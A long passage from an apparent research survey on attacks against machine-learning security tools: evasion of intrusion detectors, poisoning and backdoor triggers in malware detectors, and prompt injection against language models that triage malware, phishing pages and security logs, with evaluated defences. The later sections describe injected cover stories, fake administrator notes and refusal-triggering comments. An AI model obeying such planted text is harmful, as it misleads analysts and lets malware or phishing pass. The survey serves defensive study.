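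The paper considers simple *blind* changes the more likely threat. An intruder can make them without knowing anything about the model, querying it or computing gradients. Retraining is also unlikely to stop them, because they do not depend on the details of a particular model. The paper did not test such changes and relies for this point on *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, 2024).

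The 2024 study used recorded traffic from a real organisation with more than 300 computers. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi altered malicious packets, for example by adding up to 100 random bytes, and tested 48 detectors on traffic from periods of eight days and four years. The detectors had become less effective as the traffic changed, and the alterations lowered detection further overall. But in some cases they made the malicious traffic easier to detect, and an intruder who gets no feedback would not know whether an alteration had made detection less likely or more likely.

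Verkerken and colleagues consider even this kind of test unrealistic, because it involves changing packets that another device has already recorded. A real intruder gives commands to a computer and does not decide exactly what the router will record. Verkerken and colleagues reviewed 316 papers and found that earlier work had overlooked attacks that start from the commands. In such an attack, which they call a *host-space perturbation*, the intruder reaches the same goal from the same computers with different operations, for instance by searching a network for open services more slowly.

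The main experiment used a tool that guesses passwords for remote logins. A detector caught every flow that the tool produced with one command, but none after the researchers changed a single character of that command. This happened both on benchmark datasets and in a real network. The detector had probably learned to recognise the traffic of one particular command rather than password guessing in general.

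Adding the second command's traffic to the training data would probably fix that gap, but attack tools have many other settings that might also evade the detector. This is the most realistic evidence for evasion, since the intruder doesn't need to know which features the detector uses and the altered traffic is always valid. However, the researchers could see the detector's results, so the evidence does not show that an intruder would know which setting to change.

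### Defences that look for manipulation

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, describe a more elaborate defence. It runs six different models on each flow and calculates a suspicion score:

suspicion = α · H + β · D + γ · A

H measures how uncertain the combined prediction is, D how much the six models disagree, and A how far the flow is from ordinary harmless traffic. The weights α, β and γ sum to 1. If a flow looks suspicious, the system estimates the type of attack and relies more on the models that handle that type best.

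Olukola and Rahimi compared AMDS with an ordinary vote among the six models, with and without adversarial training. They again used CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and changed only feature values. The table shows accuracy.

| Traffic | Ordinary vote | With adversarial training | AMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.3% | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| Gradient-based attacks (average of five) | 92.5% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Random noise added to each feature | 54.5% | 53.4% | 83.8% |
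| Every feature shifted by a constant fraction | 49.1% | 48.9% | 55.2% |

Crude changes did far more damage than gradient-based ones, but they were also larger, at about 5% of a feature's usual spread compared with 2% for the basic gradient attack. The result may therefore be weaker evidence for worrying about blind attacks than it seems. Adding noise to every feature separately also produces contradictory totals, which real traffic does not have.

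The main drawback of AMDS is that it would make more mistakes, about 37,000 in a million unaltered flows compared with about 17,000 for the ordinary vote. Olukola and Rahimi also set the threshold for reporting manipulation at a false positive rate of 10%, which is very high for a busy network, although a quick first check clears about three quarters of the samples before the system calculates a score. AMDS adds little computing time, and checking a flow takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

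AMDS was tested against attackers who knew the whole defence, a test many studies omit. It classified 94.4% of samples correctly under the stronger of two such attacks, but the ordinary vote classified 95.8% correctly under the same attack, so the result is little evidence for the defence. On a second dataset, UNSW-NB15, AMDS was no better than the ordinary vote, and both had an accuracy of about 53% under attack.

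*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) proposes a defence against the same group's attack of June 2025. The defence adds small random changes to the features before classification, so that an attacker who watches response times or memory use draws the wrong conclusions. It increased running time by at most 6% and raised accuracy under that attack from 85.2% to 89.1%.

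But the share of malicious flows detected fell from 18% to 3%. With this defence, the detector raised almost no alarms. A detector that raised none would also have scored 89.1%, because only 11% of the test traffic was malicious.

### How far the data can be trusted

The gradient attacks, the June 2025 attack and the defences described earlier all relied on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, an eight-year-old dataset of staged traffic. Other researchers have found errors in its features and labels. elShehaby and Matrawy confirmed such problems, removed extreme values for their retraining experiment, and used a corrected version for their work on small networks. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than if they had used traffic from several networks.

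The near-perfect results before the attacks are also questionable. If a network with one hidden layer can learn the task in eight seconds, the malicious traffic in the dataset may be easy to recognise. In the password-guessing experiment, a detector with a perfect score failed completely when the tool ran with a slightly different command. When a detector's score falls from 99% to 16% under attack, the 99% may already overstate the protection it would have provided in practice.

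elShehaby and Matrawy have a strong case against attacks that overwrite features inside a detector. The evidence does not support extending it to evasion in general. An intruder who runs a familiar tool with different settings needs neither the model nor its features, and daily retraining would help only if the new traffic reached the training data with the right label. How often this works against detectors in use is unknown. To find out, researchers would have to run altered tools in working networks, without seeing the alerts, against detectors that the owners have set to a tolerable number of false alarms.

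## Corrupting the data that malware detectors learn from

Like network detectors, malware detectors need correct labels each time their owners retrain them, and attackers can submit files to the services that supply the training data. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day. Analysts can't label that many by hand, so developers largely automate collecting files, labeling them and retraining their models.

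### How an attacker's file becomes training data

According to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), a good detector may need tens or hundreds of millions of labelled programs. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it is so varied. Security companies therefore often rely on VirusTotal and similar services, which accept files from anyone. The labels come from antivirus engines' verdicts, so an attacker can choose which files to submit but can't label them directly.

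An attacker may still be able to influence the label, because antivirus engines often react to a few bytes, while learned models respond to the file as a whole. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited this difference in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* by changing a tiny part of a file, which reversed the engines' verdicts but left the file almost the same to the model. A model trained on such files also learns the wrong label for the original program.

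Poisoning also removes a constraint that makes evasion difficult, because a file that serves only as training data never has to run.

### Three aims, and how few files they may need

Attackers may want to corrupt a detector for different reasons:

- *General loss of accuracy*: the detector misses more malware or flags more harmless files, until its owner can no longer rely on it.
- *A hidden trigger*, also called a backdoor: the detector learns to treat a certain pattern as a sign of harmless software. The attacker later adds the pattern to malware.
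- *False alarms*: the detector flags a particular harmless program, which hurts the company that makes it.

The last two aims can require very few files. Suppose only ten of the 100,000 files in a training set closely resemble a certain accounting program, and all ten are labeled "harmless". If an attacker gets 50 near-copies of the program labeled "malicious" into the set, they control 0.05% of the data but 50 of the 60 files that resemble the program. The detector will probably flag the program, while its accuracy on other files hardly changes.

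### Spam filters came first

Early spam filters learned word frequencies from messages that users had marked as spam or legitimate. If spammers added ordinary words to their messages, a filter could associate those words with spam and block legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam. In two tests, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%.

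Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, who made SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages, also showed that an attacker could stop a victim from receiving one specific email. A company might use this to keep a competitor's offer from reaching a customer. In "interesting paper", a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) called the work very similar to the 2004 experiment and reported no sign of spammers using such attacks.

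### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

In May 2026, Dolejš and colleagues simulated a company that regularly adds new files to its detector's training data. The detector was a set of decision trees. The researchers used 40% of a collection of Windows programs to train it, 20% as the incoming files, 20% to train a filter for those files, and 20% for testing.

The attacker had grey-box knowledge, meaning they knew roughly which features the detector used and could get public data that also appeared in the feed, but had neither the company's model nor its private training data. The researchers trained a surrogate model and altered malware to evade it, using an extended version of GAMMA, the attack that adds material from harmless programs. They then put the altered malware into the training data, labelled "harmless".

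| Added to each malicious file | Poisoned share of training data | Malware detected | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% |
| 2 imports | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| 8 imports and 8 sections | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% |

The lightest alteration, adding two imports, did the most damage even though it produced the smallest share of poisoned files. The detector missed about 14% of malicious files instead of 5.3%. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that lightly altered files lie closer to the boundary between malicious and harmless software. The alteration fooled the surrogate in only 2.9% of cases, so the disguise contributed little. The surrogate had mistaken roughly 30% of the malware for harmless software before any alteration. Much of the poison may therefore have been almost ordinary malware with a wrong label. When the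 researchers labelled the same kind of files correctly, the detector's performance remained stable.

Lowering the retrained detector's threshold might also recover much of the lost detection, though it would cause more false alarms. The retrained detector used a threshold of 0.79 instead of 0.60 and flagged far fewer harmless files. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores separate malware from harmless files across all thresholds, barely changed (0.9922 before and 0.9918 after).

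#### The filter

As a defence, Dolejš and colleagues trained three models, each on a different aspect of a file: how often each byte value occurs, its strings and libraries, and its structure. A file could enter the training data only if all three models gave it the same label. This filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files, but the structural model alone stopped 94.2%, so the other two added little.

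The 95.6% figure applies to files with eight added imports and eight added sections, which did much less damage than those with two added imports. The researchers say the filter easily detects files with added imports, but they give no exact rate for the most damaging group. They also did not measure how well the detector worked after training on the files that passed the filter.

The filter also held back 15.5% of the legitimate data. In a feed of 100,000 clean files, 15,500 would need another check or never reach the detector. The three models may disagree most often about unfamiliar files, which are the ones a detector most needs to learn from.

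The experiment used a reduced set of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning. The effect might be much smaller at a company with millions of files and several sources of labels, or larger if an attacker kept submitting files.

### Wrong labels on disguised malware

Košťál and Jureček also used their collection of altered malware to test poisoning. They trained 99 detectors on each of two datasets, varying how much altered malware the training data contained and what share of that malware was labelled "harmless".

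On the first dataset, a detector trained without altered malware classified 26.1% of the altered test files as harmless. After the researchers added mislabeled altered malware amounting to 0.5% of the training data, the new detector classified 92.8% as harmless. Both detectors had an F1 score of 0.996 on ordinary files, so a developer who tested only on such files would not have noticed the attack.

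Adding the same kind of files with correct labels made the detectors more robust, as in adversarial training. On the first dataset, this generally worked even when 10% of the added files had the wrong label, but at 20% or more the detectors became easier to fool. On the second dataset, the detectors could tolerate 20% wrong labels and sometimes 30%. An attacker whose files mostly get the right label would therefore help the defender.

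The jump to 92.8% probably overstates the danger to a well-trained detector. The first dataset contained many similar files from only 17 malware families, and a detector trained on it caught 27.5% of the malware in the second dataset. The same attack programs also produced the altered files used for both training and testing. The detector may have learned to treat traces of those programs as signs of harmless software, which would help only an attacker who kept using the same programs.

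### Hidden triggers

Severi and colleagues studied a way to plant a hidden trigger in a malware detector without mislabeling any training data. The attacker adds a certain combination of feature values to harmless programs and submits them. Antivirus engines correctly label these programs as harmless, and a detector trained on them learns to associate the combination with harmless software. Malware with the same combination may then evade detection.

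They tested this on EMBER, whose training set contains 600,000 labelled Windows programs. When the attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless programs, poisoning with 6,000 files (1% of the training set) and a trigger of eight features cut detection of malware with the trigger from 100% to less than 3%. Overall accuracy barely changed.

A real attacker would have less freedom. Severi and colleagues' software could reliably set only 17 of the 2,351 features in actual programs. When the researchers used only those features and poisoned the same number of files, the decision trees still caught 56% to 83% of the malware with the trigger, depending on how the trigger was chosen. In sandbox tests, harmless programs always kept their label after the researchers added the trigger, but only 61% to 66% of the altered malware still worked.

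The most effective triggers were also the easiest to find. A method that looks for unusual files, limited to the 32 most important features, removed all 6,000 poisoned files along with about 11,000 ordinary harmless programs. The same method found only 204 of the 6,000 files when the trigger imitated combinations common in real software, but the decision trees still caught 83% of the malware with that trigger.

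### False alarms on chosen programs

In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) made antivirus engines flag harmless Android apps by adding a small file that the engines already detected as malicious. They put the file in a place where it had no effect on the app and that common machine-learning detectors don't analyze. They uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, and an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each one. To confirm that the file caused the detections, they rebuilt 20,284 apps without it, and no engine flagged any of them.

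To avoid polluting public data, the researchers simulated the next step by adding five TikTok variants labeled "malicious" (0.015% of the data) to a training set of about 32,000 apps. With the false positive rate set at 1%, four of five detectors flagged the real TikTok in every run, and the fifth did so in 80% of runs. At a stricter 0.1%, two of the five never flagged it. The experiment tested only one target, and the variants were altered feature values rather than real apps.

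Lowering the overall detection rate took far more files. When Lan and colleagues mislabelled 328 harmless apps, about 1% of the training set, detection fell by at most two percentage points at a false positive rate of 1%. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a neural network's detection rate fell from 55% to 43%.

Yang and colleagues poisoned the training data of Windows malware detectors so that they would flag chosen harmless programs and accept chosen malware. They took labels from 13 antivirus engines and added 100 altered copies of each target to the training data. Eight detectors then misclassified an average of 92% of the 60 original targets. They report the attacker's share of the training set as 0.06% per target, but the copies of all 60 targets together made up about 3.7%. Six existing defences lowered the success rate only to between 82% and 87%.

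### What a realistic attacker could achieve

These experiments mostly assume that the poisoned files reach the training set. Someone who uploads a file to VirusTotal doesn't know which companies will download it or how they will select their data. Developers of Android detectors often take their harmless samples from Google Play, for example, so an attacker who wanted to poison those samples would first have to get an app into the store.

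Developers can also discard near-copies. Dolejš and colleagues did this with their own collection before their experiment. The same step might have removed many of the 100 copies that Yang and colleagues made of each target. Yang and colleagues recommend limiting the number or weight of very similar files, but have not tested this against their attack. Securelist, a Kaspersky site, recommends that no small group of users or internet addresses supply most of the training data. This would force an attacker to spread submissions over many accounts.

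Labelling is a further obstacle, and its size depends on the attacker's aim. Yang and colleagues altered harmless Windows programs so that the number of VirusTotal engines flagging them rose from zero to an average of 26, well above the ten or so that many developers require to label a file malicious. But EMBER required at least 40, so neither these programs nor the Android apps would typically have been labelled malicious under its rule. Making malware look harmless was harder. The alterations reduced the average from 52 engines to 29, so almost any rule would still have labelled the files correctly. The evidence that attackers could cause false alarms is therefore stronger than the evidence that they could get ordinary malware labelled harmless.

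Someone has flooded VirusTotal with altered malware at least once. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, McAfee researchers noticed a sudden rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had used a program to produce many variants of a single file and submitted them within a short time. Some variants didn't run but still got the family's label. The report doesn't establish that the sender wanted to poison a model or that any detector performed worse, but it does show that broken files can get labels. A developer could guard against this by running a sample of the files before training.

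None of these experiments followed a detector through repeated retraining, so it is unclear how long poisoning lasts. A wrong label would do damage until the file was removed from the training set or the label was corrected. Rescanning could correct the label only if the antivirus engines had changed their verdicts. In the AVHunter tests, seven months of updates changed few verdicts, but the vendors had never received the altered files. Analysts might notice files on VirusTotal sooner, because its subscribers can access them. A hidden trigger in harmless programs could last longer, because the programs are correctly labeled and rescanning would leave them in the training set.

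## Language models that read malware and alerts

Poisoning misleads a detector during training. Malware writers can also mislead a large language model while it examines a file, because the model reads text from the file, and they chose much of that text.

### What the models read

VirusTotal's Code Insight summarises code for analysts, and Microsoft's Copilot in Defender analyses suspicious files. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools typically work. A whole program is usually too long for a language model, so conventional software first extracts selected evidence, such as imports, section names and readable text. The model receives this evidence along with its instructions and returns a verdict, a confidence score and an explanation. Security staff use the result for *triage*, deciding which files to examine first.

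Analysts also connect models to reverse-engineering tools, which turn a finished program back into something like source code, and ask them what a function does. Check Point Research warns that some of these set-ups let the model run commands on a computer. In security operations centres, where staff monitor an organisation's systems, models label alerts, summarise incidents and recommend responses. The models work from logs that record, for example, which web address a visitor requested or which user name they tried. An intruder can choose the address and the user name, so the request that carries the attack can also carry text for the model to read, as Pandey and Bhujang point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026).

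A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to analyse as one stream of text. Developers can mark where the material begins, but models do not reliably keep the two separate. A sentence inside a file can therefore affect the model as if the analyst had written it. This attack is called prompt injection, and Google also listed it among the possible exploits of Chrome's language model.

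### How this differs from a classical adversarial example

An attacker can target a language model by writing a few sentences, whereas attackers who targeted Magika had to calculate which bytes would change its answer. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) mentions an earlier attack on a language model that used automated search, but none of the text found in real malware so far seems to have required it.

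The size of the added text hardly matters, as with other changes to malware, because an attacker can put it in a comment or an unused section, which the computer never executes. On a phishing page, the attacker can put it in code that the browser does not display, so the victim sees nothing unusual. The spelling mistakes that Yuan and colleagues tested, by contrast, made many people suspicious.

The closest earlier case is Cylance's model, which could be fooled with strings from a computer game. Those strings were irrelevant to a person, whereas text injected to influence a language model works through its meaning, so an analyst who finds it can usually tell what it is for. This also makes it risky for the attacker, because harmless software rarely contains messages to an AI analyst.

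### Text found in real malware

In June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded an unfinished malware sample to VirusTotal. It contained a passage apparently written for an AI model, according to Check Point's *AI Evasion*. The Stack reported that the passage worked on some chatbots, including ChatGPT 4o, but consistently failed in production systems with even basic checks.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's research group Talos, is the broadest survey so far. It traced such text through four malware families, with 84 samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment telling AI models that the script is harmless. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at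 least four separate actors. None was a variant of FRUITSHELL, so their makers had evidently copied the comment.

In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, so the average across all techniques was presumably lower. Fetterman considers them easy to add but inconsistent. Success in a test run also does not mean that malware got past a customer's defences. Still, a success rate of about one in three would be useful to an attacker who only has to copy in a comment, as long as the comment does not reveal that the file is malicious.

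In September 2026, the antivirus company ESET described a different approach, which the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The group's script, which installs further malware, contained a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, named after the technique, explains that language models are trained to decline such requests. The attackers apparently hoped that a model would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code.

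The intent is fairly clear, because the comment serves no other purpose and ESET notes that the group's malware had also checked for ordinary analysis tools in other recent attacks. However, BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that public reports do not name any model or product that the comment defeated. ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group expected an AI system among the target's defences, but the group may only have copied a trick that was already circulating, since software packages with similar text had appeared by June.

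Attackers have tried at least four kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Apparent purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance that the file is harmless | A favourable verdict | FRUITSHELL and nine later scripts |
| Invented system messages | Steering the model away from the analysis | Gaslight, malware for Apple computers |
| A request that models normally refuse | Ending the analysis early | The GuardBreaker script |
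| One phrase repeated tens of thousands of times | Using up the amount of text the model can take in | A malicious JavaScript package |

Cisco, ESET and Check Point all sell security products and benefit from attention to new threats, although Talos's 35% is not especially alarming. Some of Talos's 84 samples may also never have reached a victim. Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, examined 405 malware samples connected with AI in some way, and only 12 had reached computers in ordinary use, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*. Most of those 405 samples had nothing to do with prompt injection.

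### A cover story instead of a command

Choi and colleagues tested whether a believable explanation would mislead a language model better than an instruction would. They added a short text to each malicious Windows program, presenting the program as part of a genuine security product. Such products monitor other programs and the screen, so this gave an innocent reason for functions that would otherwise look suspicious. The text contained no instructions to the model, and the suspicious evidence remained visible.

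The attacker could not see the model or its instructions and had one attempt per file. The researchers started with 50 malicious programs and kept the 35 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated as malicious without any attack. They used these to compare three models, which could answer "benign", "unknown", "suspicious" or "malicious".

| Model | Rated benign after the attack | Rated anything other than malicious |
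|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

Direct commands to call the file harmless changed none of Gemini's verdicts to "benign", so a model's resistance to crude injection is little evidence that it will resist a good story. When the text merely presented the program as an academic sample, Gemini rated 40% of the files as benign. This rose to 51% when the text described the program as an authorised security test, and to 83% with a basic version of the security-product story. Only the security-product story explained why the program needed its particular functions.

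The same approach worked less well with Linux malware. Gemini rated 16 of 40 samples as benign, and the other two models hardly changed their verdicts. Much of this malware was designed to take over routers and similar devices, which a security product would have little reason to do.

The last column of the table overstates the effect on GPT-5.5 Pro, because the study counted every verdict lower than Gemini's original one as a downgrade. GPT-5.5 Pro had apparently rated nine of its 25 files as suspicious before the attack, so the added text could have lowered its verdict on at most 16. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the oldest of the three models, and its poor result may not apply to newer ones. The researchers did not run the altered programs to check that they still worked. They relied on having left the code and imports unchanged, much as Pierazzi and colleagues relied on their added code being designed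 never to run.

The change also affected ordinary antivirus software. Windows Defender detected 39 of the 50 original programs but missed ten of those after the change. Defender does not interpret the story, so the new section and altered file details must have interfered with its signature matching or other checks.

### Phishing pages with text for the detector

Phishing detectors based on language models usually examine a page's address, code and screenshot. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands. They then made 2,000 versions of these pages, each with one of 25 messages inserted in one of eight places. Without the messages, every model they tested recognised all the pages as phishing.

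They tested the models with a minimal prompt that asked whether the page was phishing, with detailed instructions for checking the page, and with their own defence, InjectDefuser. InjectDefuser marks everything from the page as untrusted, looks up the brand's genuine web addresses and checks that the answer has the required format. The last two columns of the table show how many of 250 legitimate websites each model wrongly flagged.

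| Model | Attack success, minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser | False positives, minimal prompt | False positives, InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The defence worked very well with GPT-5, the strongest of the four models. With Gemma, the smallest, more than a third of the attacks still succeeded and a quarter of legitimate sites triggered an alarm, which no mail or browser company could accept. More detailed instructions alone were not a reliable fix, since they made Grok easier to fool.

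Claims that the page was part of a training course or research project, similar to the cover story in the malware study, worked best. They succeeded 58.3% of the time on GPT-5 with the minimal prompt. Text that visitors to the page could not see was generally more effective than visible text or text in pictures.

Koide and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the model failed to answer "phishing" in a usable form, so refusals and garbled answers counted along with pages the model accepted. This measure makes sense for a system that lets a page through when the model refuses or garbles its answer, but a system that sent those pages to an analyst would miss fewer phishing pages.

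The researchers also added messages to 25 real phishing sites that all four models had recognised, which made 225 altered pages. The attacks succeeded 52.0% of the time against GPT-5 with the minimal prompt and 8.9% with InjectDefuser. Both rates are higher than those for the imitation pages, perhaps partly because this test used only three kinds of message, including the most effective one. Two of the three researchers work for NTT Security, which sells security services.

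### False notes in the logs

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, by having it label security log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. They generated 200 entries for each test, 120 of them malicious, and added text to the malicious ones in fields that an intruder could control.

Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack as benign, but a false note from a supposed administrator did so 68% of the time. Summaries were more vulnerable. When the added text imitated the end of the log followed by a finished verdict, 96% of summaries left out the attack, played it down or drew a harmless conclusion. Almost none contained a "benign" label, so software that checked only for that label would have missed the problem. Text disguised as encoded data had no effect on the summaries, which suggests that the model did not simply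 overlook attacks on its own.

The researchers tried three increasingly strict defences. The strictest, which limited the model to a few fixed answers, cut the attacker's average success rate across all tasks and kinds of text from 26.6% to 11.8%. These averages understate the remaining risk because they include two kinds of text that mostly failed even without a defence. Under the strictest defence, the false administrator's note still got 33% of attacks labelled as benign, compared with 15% under the defence that only marked the log fields as untrusted data. The model could still take the note into account when choosing among the fixed answers.

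### Intrusion detectors that look up earlier cases

Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, studied a network intrusion detector that uses *retrieval-augmented generation*. The detector turns the features of a flow into a written description and searches a knowledge base of 2,000 labelled records for the five that most resemble the new traffic. A language model, Mistral-7B, then reads the description and the five records and classifies the traffic.

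An attacker who can write to the knowledge base can poison it by copying records of real attacks and labelling the copies "benign". When similar attack traffic arrives, the search finds these copies, and the model receives them as examples of harmless traffic. Unlike poisoned training data, a false record takes effect without retraining. The attacker can also add instructions to a record, so that the model reads them whenever the search selects it.

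Few outsiders could edit a company's own records, but Apurba and colleagues assume that some of the material comes from shared collections or external threat reports, which an attacker might influence. They let the attacker add up to 30% false records, but acknowledge that a well-run security team would normally prevent tampering on that scale.

The paper's defence compares each record's label with its content. It lowers the search ranking of records labelled "benign" that look more like known attacks, and of records that resemble known injection texts. The table shows the average F1 score across ten kinds of traffic, where 1 is perfect.

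| False records added | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

At poisoning rates of 5% and above, the detector did slightly worse with the defence than without it. The paper emphasises that the defended system kept 57% of its original score at 30% poisoning, but the undefended system kept 62%. Apurba and colleagues explain that moving suspicious records down the list can also displace useful ones. In a smaller test with a single run, adding one or two false records made no difference.

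The number of records affected the success of injected instructions far more than the defence did. When the model received only one record, containing the attacker's text, the attack changed the model's classification in 35% to 55% of cases, depending on the wording. When the model also received four clean records, the rate fell to between 0.6% and 2.4%. Apurba and colleagues did not test attacks that altered several of the five records.

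The detector performed poorly even without an attack. An ordinary set of decision trees scored 0.678 on the same traffic, more than twice the language model's score before any attack. In another test, the search found at least one record of the right kind in only 19% of cases. A model that relies so little on good records may also react differently to false ones, so the results are weak evidence about a retrieval-based detector that works well. Apurba and colleagues recommend using their detector alongside a conventional one, mainly because theirs can generate explanations for its verdicts.

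### Keeping the evidence apart from the instructions

Fetterman advises keeping the models but treating text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. The easiest way to attempt this is to tell the model to do so. Choi and colleagues added a few sentences to Gemini's prompt, telling it that the attacker controls strings and file details and requiring it to verify any claims in them. The number of malicious programs it rated as benign fell from 29 of 35 to 15, but a 43% miss rate is still far too high. The test included no harmless programs, so it does not show how many false alarms the more sceptical prompt would cause.

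Santos-Grueiro compared this kind of separation with a control outside the model. He built 20 test programs containing text that tried to make a reverse-engineering assistant take an unsafe action, and gave them to two models. The models proposed the action in 35 of 40 cases, but never for clean versions of the same programs. When the assistant presented the programs' text strictly as data, the models still proposed the action in 15 cases. Separate software then checked each proposal against what the analyst had authorised, blocking all 15 and allowing all 40 legitimate requests.

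The outside check works because it does not depend on the model recognising the deception. But it can only control actions, so it cannot prevent a false verdict or a misleading summary. In a later test with real analysis tools, the planted text led to no unsafe proposals, so the evidence for the check comes from the simpler set-up.

Even a model that ignores instructions can misjudge the evidence. Suppose a program contains an unused line of text that mentions stealing passwords. One tool lists it as a string, a second displays it in the reconstructed code and a third repeats it in a summary. A model might count these as three separate signs that the program steals passwords. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with real tools, a rule that counted records separately accepted all 32 such false claims. A stricter rule, which grouped records with the same origin, rejected all of them and still accepted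 all 32 claims that had proper support. The stricter rule requires the software to record where each piece of evidence came from. The test system did this, but an ordinary collection of tools may not.

Defenders can also search for the injected text. Fetterman argues that it is always detectable because it must be in plain text for the model to read. That is true of copied comments such as FRUITSHELL's, which a simple signature would catch, but the argument is less convincing for a cover story that reads like ordinary product information. In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, Crawford and McClure (2026) looked for injected text in the output of reverse-engineering tools and then tried to disguise it. According to Santos-Grueiro, follow-up work of this kind tested a pattern filter and a neural classifier on 20 programs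 and found ways past both.

BugsToday recommends that a model's refusal should lead to further examination and never count as a clean result. Under this rule, GuardBreaker's comment would draw attention to the script instead of protecting it. But ESET warns that attackers might push files towards human review to cause delays. None of these studies measured how many extra files analysts would have to examine.

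The model's verdict matters less if other layers of detection can overrule it. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) notes that signatures and behavioural rules still work on files with text meant to trigger a refusal, so the trick mainly threatens systems that consult a language model first. Windows Defender still caught 29 of the 50 programs altered to carry a cover story, regardless of Gemini's verdict, which gives a rough idea of how much a second layer would help. It is unclear how many of the other 21 Gemini also missed, and therefore how many would get past both.

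## How the cases compare in what they assume about the attacker

The eight cases make very different assumptions about the attacker. Each row of the table describes one main experiment from a case, except the fifth, which describes pages made by real phishers.

| Target | In use? | Attacker's knowledge | Feedback needed | Limits on changes | Measure of success | Defender's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
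| Android: Drebin and its hardened version | No | Whole model and training data | None | App must install and start | Detected malware that then evades | Hardened version, also evaded |
| Windows: CylancePROTECT | Yes | Nearly the whole model, extracted from the product | Exact scores, obtained offline | Program must still run | Malicious files rated harmless | Three-part fix |
| Gmail: Magika | Yes | Whole model, published by Google | A few test emails to confirm the model | Only bytes the file does not need | Wrong file type; delivery of one PDF | Private model with a secret key |
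| Chrome: image classifier | Yes | Whole model, extracted from the browser | None | Page must look almost the same and still work | Detected pages that then pass | None reported |
| Phishing: a security company's detector | Yes | Unknown, probably little | At most, whether a blocklist includes the page | Page must still deceive people | Pages that left the detector unsure | Analysts checked doubtful pages |
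| Network intrusion: models trained on staged traffic | No | Whole model | None | Size of each feature change only | Fall in accuracy | Daily retraining, simulated |
| Poisoning: simulated Windows detector | No | Rough features and some public data | None | Only adds material; wrong label assumed | Fall in malware detected | Filter for new files, partly tested |
| Language models rating Windows malware | Models yes, set-up no | Neither the model nor its instructions | None, one attempt per file | Only adds text; code unchanged | Malicious files rated harmless | Warning in the instructions |

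Whether white-box access is a fair assumption depends largely on where the model runs. Researchers attacked three deployed products with full or nearly full knowledge of their models, which the vendors had either published (Gmail) or shipped to customers (Cylance and Chrome). The network experiments gave the attacker the same knowledge, but an intrusion detector normally runs inside the victim's network, where an outsider cannot copy it.

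What an attacker knows also affects how much feedback they need. An attacker with a copy of the model can test attempts offline, whereas the black-box attacks on Android detectors relied on an exact score after every attempt.

The success rates measure different things, so they can't be ranked. The 100% for Android is the share of apps that got past the only model they faced, while the 90% for Gmail is the share of files that got past one of many steps. The phishers' 100 pages do not give a success rate.

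### What 88 research papers assumed

Eight cases are a small sample. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading academic security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave a cost in money, and about half released their code.

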